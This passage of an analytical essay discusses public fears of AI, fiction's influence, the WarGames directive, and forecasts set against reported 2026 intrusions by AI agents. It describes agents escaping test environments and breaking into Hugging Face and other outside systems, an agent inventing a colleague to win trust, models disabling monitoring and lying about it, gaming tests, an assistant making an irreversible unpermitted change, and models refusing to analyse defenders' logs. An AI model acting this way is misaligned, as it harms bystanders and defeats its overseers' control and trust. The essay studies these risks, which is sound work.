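Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots*. Two of them had earlier sorted the ideas in 300 fictional and non-fictional works into four hopes about AI and four matching fears. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots and 42% described computers doing something like thinking.

The researchers then showed people one sentence for each hope and fear. They called one fear "uprising". Of the respondents, 44% had heard of it, 45% found it concerning and 30% thought it likely to come true. But people read only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", so they could agree without imagining a revolt, a robot or any ill will. More people (55%) had heard that humans might rely too much on machines and lose jobs and relationships to them, and 51% found that concerning.

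Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, too few for Cave and colleagues to judge its influence. The survey didn't ask people where they got their ideas, so those who didn't mention fiction may still have been influenced by it.

Newer polls suggest that Americans worry about AI acting on its own but worry more about people using it to do harm. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found the same order of concern. In Britain, a King's College London survey in May found more fear than excitement about AI, with jobs a major concern, according to Euronews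 (2026).

People can use a film to describe a fear that didn't come from it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who responded to an October poll, brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

The autumn polls followed months of news about real intrusions, so they don't show how much films, rather than events, shaped people's answers. But they are evidence against the idea that most people expect only a robot revolt. If anything, the more common expectation, that a person will misuse AI, is the one that misled Hugging Face in July.

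### Whether stories change judgements

There is little direct evidence that fiction changes how people judge the risks of AI. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons for *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). Those who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more likely to oppose the weapons. The films may have persuaded them, or people who already disliked such weapons may have remembered the films better.

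*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether humanlike descriptions of AI change people's views of it. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a briefing packet. Another group read material about the risks of AI, to check that a single reading could shift opinion at all. Researchers could use the same design to test the effect of a short story or a film clip instead of a briefing packet.

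Comparing countries might also help show whether fiction affects how quickly institutions recognize a dangerous AI. The Royal Society contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japan, where fiction more often treats intelligent machines as friends or tools (*Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018)). If fiction has a strong effect, Japanese institutions might be slower than British and American ones to suspect an agent. But these institutions also differ in many other ways, so a difference in speed would be weak evidence by itself.

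No known study shows that fiction delayed or sped up any institution's recognition of an AI agent. A good way to test this would be to give security staff different stories, then the same logs, and time how long they take to suspect an agent. The published accounts of the 2026 intrusions don't show whether fiction had an effect either. Hugging Face compared its intruder to an "agentic attacker" from the security industry's forecasts, not to anything in a film.

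### When a real warning sounds like a film

One argument against fiction came from participants in the Royal Society workshops, who worried that implausible robots would distract people from problems that are harder to turn into a story, such as fragile digital infrastructure. They were right about the infrastructure. The stray agents in India got in through exposed keys and weak passwords, which people would not find by looking for signs of consciousness.

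Films can also make a sound warning look silly. The Royal Society noted that many British news outlets illustrated articles about AI safety with the Terminator. A reader who sees that picture above a serious article may reasonably take the article for entertainment.

Correcting the film version of dangerous AI can leave people too relaxed. In 2026, Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* told readers that the robots were not staging a rebellion and that such incidents usually happen inside controlled test environments, although it had just described how OpenAI's agent got out of one. The Royal Society's report was reassuring in a milder way. It said that many stories concerned technology decades or even centuries away, and warned governments against regulating things that would never need it. Human-like robots may still be far off, but eight years after the report, agents were already escaping their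 operators' control.

A less dramatic picture than science fiction's would be more useful. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher in Hyderabad, told The New Indian Express (*Rogue AI more about man than machine*) that the danger is an agent pursuing a legitimate goal in a way nobody anticipated. For example, an agent told to cut a company's computing costs might switch off systems the company needs.

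However, extreme fear can do some good. Some workshop participants thought frightening images of nuclear power had helped people in the industry take safety seriously early on.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

Supporters of fiction can point to a famous example, *WarGames*, a film released in June 1983. A teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer by mistake and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war. The computer, which can launch real missiles, keeps playing after he stops.

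President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that the question led to a series of studies and that 15 months later Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security. Smarter MSP, a technology blog, dates the directive to 17 September 1984.

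New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction influencing policy. But New America and TWZ both rely on Kaplan, so their agreement adds little evidence. Lou Cannon's 1991 biography of Reagan independently supports the first half of the story, describing how he recounted the film's plot at a meeting with members of Congress.

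The link from the question to the directive is less certain. The directive, since declassified, doesn't mention the film, though a formal policy would be unlikely to. It says that foreign nations make extensive use of techniques for exploiting electronic systems and that terrorists and criminals could use them too, whereas the hacker in the film is a teenager at home. It also replaced a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, so officials had a policy to update regardless of the film. In the summer of 1983, young hackers from Milwaukee broke into several computer systems, including one at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which gave officials another reason to act.

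FindLaw, drawing on Kaplan, notes that a few scientists had worried about the danger since the first days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and that American intelligence agencies were already exploiting similar weaknesses abroad. One of those scientists, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. The film was therefore probably useful because it drew the president's attention to a problem his own experts already understood.

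The influence of *WarGames* on Congress is easier to document. In 1984 a House committee cited the film in its report on the first federal computer crime law and called its portrayal of automatic dialling realistic.

The government recognized the problem but did not agree on how to respond. The directive gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting civilian government computers, which many in Congress thought went too far. In 1987 Congress gave much of that work to the civilian agency that later became NIST.

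*WarGames* is a better guide to the events of 2026 than *The Terminator*. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), a law scholar applies the film's title to any AI that pursues a fixed objective without proper limits. The film's computer has no grudge against anyone and cannot tell a game from a war. The agent in the British hacking exercise made a similar mistake when it treated a stranger's software as part of its test.

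### The argument over "rogue"

Bernard Montel, a technology officer at the security company Tenable, thinks calling AI agents "rogue" is harmful. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), he says the word makes engineering failures sound like rebellion and shifts attention from permissions and network barriers to "sci-fi debates about moral alignment". Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint about the word "escape". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand".

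These critics are right that the companies were not helpless. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the hacking test in June. The journalist Eoin Higgins goes further in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026), arguing that OpenAI does not appear to have restricted its agents from entering outside systems at all. That doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, where the agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them.

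Others use the word "rogue" because they think it describes something that needs a name. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, expects many rogue AIs within a few years and wants researchers to estimate their numbers and resources and work out how to detect them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*. The critics say the word protects his employer, but some security leaders with no such tie also think agents differ from ordinary software. They complain that company boards still treat agents like any other program, according to Tarre (2026) in *AI agents need tighter access controls, say leaders*.

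An ordinary bug does the same wrong thing until somebody repairs it, but when OpenAI closed one route in July, its agents found another within about a day of the restart. Staff who treat such an event as a software fault may fix the fault, restart the system and think the problem is solved.

There is little sign so far that the word "rogue" has protected AI companies. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, describes an unlikely coalition that wants the companies held legally responsible for these events. Quinnipiac University mentioned "rogue AI agents" when introducing its September poll, in which 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. They might have been angrier if the press had written "negligent" instead, but nobody has tested that.

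A better objection is that the word covers very different situations. Achiam has in mind systems that survive without an operator's support, but OpenAI could have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

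## Forecasting and preparation as the difference between people and prey

Like filmmakers, scientists and security agencies describe dangerous machines before anyone has met one. They published forecasts about AI agents, some with long lists of precautions, in the months before the intrusions of June and July 2026. Clams and water voles cannot prepare in this way, which is the best reason to doubt that research on prey applies to institutions.

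### Why people might do better than prey

A clam that smells an Asian shore crab for the first time can rely only on its senses and inherited responses. People can work out what a threat might look like before it exists and share a written description with strangers. They can rehearse a response, as South Korean experts did in December 2019 with an imaginary pneumonia from China, and pass laws that make precautions compulsory. When one company suffers a break-in, thousands of others can fix the same weakness without suffering a loss themselves.

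People also build the agents. Voles could not control the size of the mink that followed them into their burrows, but a developer can retrain a model, take away its tools, refuse to release it or switch it off. By May 2026 Anthropic had judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release because it was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the US government then arranged to test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before public release, having earlier dropped such reviews.

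But the organisation that can switch off an agent is usually not the one the agent breaks into. Services Australia could not stop an agent it didn't know about. Tests before public release would not have prevented the best-known intrusions either, because OpenAI was running those agents internally.

Animals also learn, some of them quickly. Carthey and Blumstein mention fish that can learn to identify a predator by smell after a single experience. When wolves returned to Yellowstone National Park, elk quickly recovered their old defences, and losing a calf seems to have been enough to make a mother wary again.

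Some animals learn from each other. In 1978 Eberhard Curio and colleagues let a blackbird watch another blackbird mobbing an owl, but arranged the view so that the first bird saw a stuffed friarbird, a harmless Australian species, where the owl should have been. The watching bird learned to mob friarbirds and taught the next bird to do the same, and the habit passed along a chain of six. (It was a false alarm, so social learning can spread level 4 naivety too.)

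Trainers can also prepare animals for a predator. Andrea Griffin, Christopher Evans and Daniel Blumstein (2001) repeatedly showed tammar wallabies a model fox just before a person appeared with a net. The wallabies became warier of the fox and also of a model cat, but not of a model goat. Security teams hope for a similar result from drills.

In all these cases the animal had to see or smell the danger, or a model of it. People have an advantage over prey because they can learn from a written description of a danger nobody has faced, but the description protects them only if somebody acts on it. British officials who rehearsed for a coronavirus outbreak in 2016 never finished the quarantine plan they had agreed on.

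### What forecasters expected

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed the evidence on AI risks for governments. It found that criminals and state-backed hackers were already using AI, but that nobody had reported an attack carried out from start to finish by an AI system. In tests, agents still lost track of long attacks and failed to recover from simple errors.

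This account of what agents could do went out of date within five months, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But Bengio and colleagues had already described most of the elements of the attack. They reported that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests. In laboratory experiments, models had switched off simulated monitoring and then given false accounts of what they had done. The researchers also warned that overly strict safeguards could hamper defenders, as happened when AI models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs.

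They made no policy recommendations, because their task was to summarise the science, but they did describe why such decisions are difficult. AI improves quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments may choose a measure that doesn't work if they act early, or be too late if they wait for proof.

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced practical guidance written with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies warned that an agent may achieve its goal through a shortcut that defeats the goal's purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarting it. The agencies also expected agents to combine tools in ways nobody had anticipated and to behave differently when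 tested.

The agencies anticipated two levels of naivety. They described an attacker exploiting a trusted agent, so the logs look legitimate and staff are slow to notice (level 1). They also cautioned that rules designed for humans do not always work on agents (level 2).

They advised using agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Operators should monitor what happens inside an agent system, as well as its inputs and outputs. They should require human approval for risky actions, such as sending data out of the network, and regularly test whether agents can get past safeguards, including barriers to communication.

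A small incident that summer closely matched the prediction about shortcuts. ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and had removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed out the next day that its May guidance had described this risk.

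In April, India's CERT-In warned organisations and individuals that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats*. On 25 May it published *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), 38 pages of measures based on the expectation that attacks would become increasingly autonomous.

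The blueprint suggests deadlines for repairs. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a vital or internet-facing system, the owner should repair or isolate it within 12 hours where feasible. The owner should fix other critical flaws exposed to the internet within a day, and high-severity flaws within five days. These deadlines are demanding, but the agents at Hugging Face took over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. CERT-In also told organisations to assume that an intruder is already inside, and to practise finding and containing one.

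### Forecasts with a different culprit

CERT-In wrote mainly about "threat actors", meaning people who use AI to attack. Bengio and colleagues also discussed cyberattacks as a form of malicious use, and covered AI systems that escape control in a separate chapter, mostly as a future danger. The May guidance did cover agents that stray without anyone's encouragement, but it was written for organisations that build or run agents, not for a government office whose website attracted a stranger's research agent.

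Such forecasts can still help a victim. Hugging Face's staff had never seen an attack by AI agents, but they recognised one that matched their industry's forecasts, so they had probably learned from a description some of what prey learn from experience. This is the best evidence in the 2026 cases that foresight helps, although the same forecasts may have led the staff to imagine a person behind the agent.

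A wrong forecast about the culprit matters less for prevention. CERT-In had recommended storing keys carefully and regularly reviewing who has access to what, and both measures help against criminals as well as stray test agents.

### Whether anyone had acted

Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic are listed as reviewers of the February report, so some people at these companies must have seen it. The May guidance was most relevant to OpenAI, which had built the agents and was running them. OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet without permission that month but let a hacking test continue in June. The monitoring used for OpenAI's public products was not active in July.

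OpenAI therefore fell well short of the agencies' advice on monitoring and barriers. It may have followed other parts of the guidance, and the public accounts don't show whether its staff had read it. But the company could have foreseen the problem, because it had both the agencies' predictions and its own agents' behaviour to learn from.

Hugging Face had made one important preparation: it used a language model to sort its security alerts. But it had not chosen and tested a model it could run on its own machines in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues had already described the problem with safeguards five months earlier, though they had not explained how to solve it.

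The guidance appeared seven weeks before an agent broke into the Medicare portal, and another Australian government agency was one of its main authors. There is no public sign that Services Australia changed the portal in response. It had little reason to, because it was not running an agent there. The portal needed the ordinary security work that experts had recommended for decades.

There is too little evidence from India to judge. CERT-In later investigated and found exposed keys, weak passwords and forgotten test systems, so the victims had not taken all the precautions in its blueprint before the intrusions. But the dates of the intrusions are not public, and some may have happened before the blueprint was published.

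No public account shows that any of these institutions changed a defence because of a warning from that spring. This is weaker evidence against foresight than it sounds, because companies rarely explain why they tightened a password rule, and an organisation that heeded a warning and kept an agent out would seldom appear in a list of victims. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare blocked the same agent on the morning the agent broke into the Medicare portal, but the institute's controls may have been in place for years.

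Organisations also had little time to prepare. A large one could read the blueprint on 25 May, approve the money for the work in June and still have most of its old systems in July. Prey get no notice of a new predator, but a few weeks' notice is of little use to an organisation that takes a year to replace its software.

### What agents already know about people

The "novelty disadvantage" that introduced predators face among unfamiliar prey is probably much smaller for AI agents. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, including security manuals, accounts of old break-ins, and advice on how to win a stranger's trust. An AI agent is therefore probably less naive about people than a newly arrived mink is about voles, though nobody has measured the difference.

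The agent in the British hacking exercise seemed to draw on such knowledge when it invented a colleague to vouch for its code. Bengio and colleagues describe a milder example, in which a game-playing AI failed to answer another player and then claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They list inferring people's beliefs and persuading people among the skills an AI system might use to escape control.

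Agents can also read what defenders publish. A model's training data might include the May guidance, and an agent with internet access can look up the rules a security company uses to detect intruders. Voles don't have this problem, because a mink cannot study their burrows in advance. Publishing is still usually worthwhile because many defences, such as cancelling a password, work even when the intruder knows about them.

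An agent can know a lot about people in general without knowing what it will find in a particular place. The agents at Hugging Face and the one in the British exercise misunderstood their tests, which led to attacks on outsiders. An agent's ignorance can therefore make it more dangerous to bystanders.

People can also study agents more closely than any prey can study a predator. Developers can run the same model thousands of times, read its recorded reasoning and try changes to its training. But the operator has most of this knowledge, and a victim gets it only if the operator shares it.

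### How far agents improve during a delay

An institution that takes two years to change its defences will face agents built on much better models. One measure of progress is the length of the tasks that agents can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Bengio and colleagues report that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2026, both Anthropic and AISI, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at roughly four months.

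If the doubling time is *D* and an institution's adaptation lag is *L*, task length grows during the lag by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

With a doubling time of four months, a five-month lag means growth by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, and a 24-month lag means growth by a factor of 2^6, or 64. The table compares the two doubling times and illustrates each lag with a delay from an earlier case.

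| Lag | Example | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Hugging Face's first repairs | 1.03 times | 1.02 times |
| 5 months | The main report on the flash crash | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 24 months | NIST's revised advice on forged faces | 64 times | 11 times |

According to Bengio and colleagues, agents in early 2026 could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. At the faster rate, with task length doubling every four months, that would grow to about 71 minutes after five months and 32 hours after two years. The two-year figure assumes the trend continues for six more doublings, and Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown plausible.

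The table shows why speed matters, but an agent that can work for 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. The model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police only had to fill in a form, and an agent that finds a working key can copy a private file in seconds. Task length matters more for an attack with many stages, because losing track of the plan had held agents back in tests.

Harm also depends on what an agent tends to do and where it runs. Bengio and colleagues say that a serious loss of control would require a capable system, a tendency to use its abilities harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Task length is evidence only of capability. A developer could double the length of the tasks a model can complete while making it more reliable, or give an agent access to a bank's systems without changing its task length at all.

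Some defences keep working as agents improve. Services Australia shut down the old Medicare system, so no agent can use that flaw again, however capable it is. A puzzle that keeps agents out only because they cannot yet solve it is much more likely to fail during a two-year delay.

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use better models too, although the calculation above assumes that defences stay the same while agents improve. Bengio and colleagues report that in the final round of a DARPA competition, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. A Google agent called Big Sleep found a critical flaw in a widely used database program. If the software's owner finds a flaw first and repairs it, attackers can no longer exploit it.

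Defenders have one natural advantage. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems that do well when they can read a program's source code do not reliably do as well without it. A company can show its private code to its own AI tools, while an outsider has to probe the running system. Defenders do not have this advantage with open-source software, which both sides can read.

Security teams also use AI to watch for intruders, as Hugging Face did in July. Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) reports that HelpAG, a security company, deployed more than 20 agents in its operations centre within six months, with other agents supervising them. The company did not say how many intruders the agents had caught. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, which would make supervision by other agents less reliable.

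Official advice on how far to trust these tools differed in May 2026. CERT-In encouraged organisations to use agents in their security centres. The other agencies wanted agents kept to low-risk work, and disconnecting a company's servers is not low-risk. An agent needs considerable power to stop a fast intruder, but with that power it could lock out the whole staff by mistake, which would be level 4 naivety. CERT-In advised automating the sorting of alerts but keeping human approval for critical actions. That approval can take too long at night or over a weekend. CME avoided this problem in 2010 by deciding in advance when its computers should pause trading, and a company could similarly let an agent disconnect one machine for ten minutes without approval.

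Most organisations seem far from using such tools. In a survey by the software company Zoho, reported by TechTarget, 90% of organisations expected AI to improve their security but only 8% were equipped to use AI-powered security tools. Kent Breaux of the security firm Proofpoint told Khaleej Times that attackers had a 50-day lead, and called the period before defenders catch up with an unfamiliar threat a "novelty gap". Both companies sell security products, and the Khaleej Times article does not explain how Proofpoint arrived at 50 days. But Bengio and colleagues give a plausible reason for some lag: defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, whereas attackers can use whatever works.

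A steady delay is less serious than a growing one. Suppose defenders always adopt a new model five months after attackers do, and task length doubles every four months. The attackers' model can then handle tasks about 2.4 times as long, and the ratio stays at 2.4 because both sides improve at the same rate. It rises to 64 only for defenders who fall two years behind. A small clinic could easily fall that far behind unless its software supplier keeps its defences up to date.
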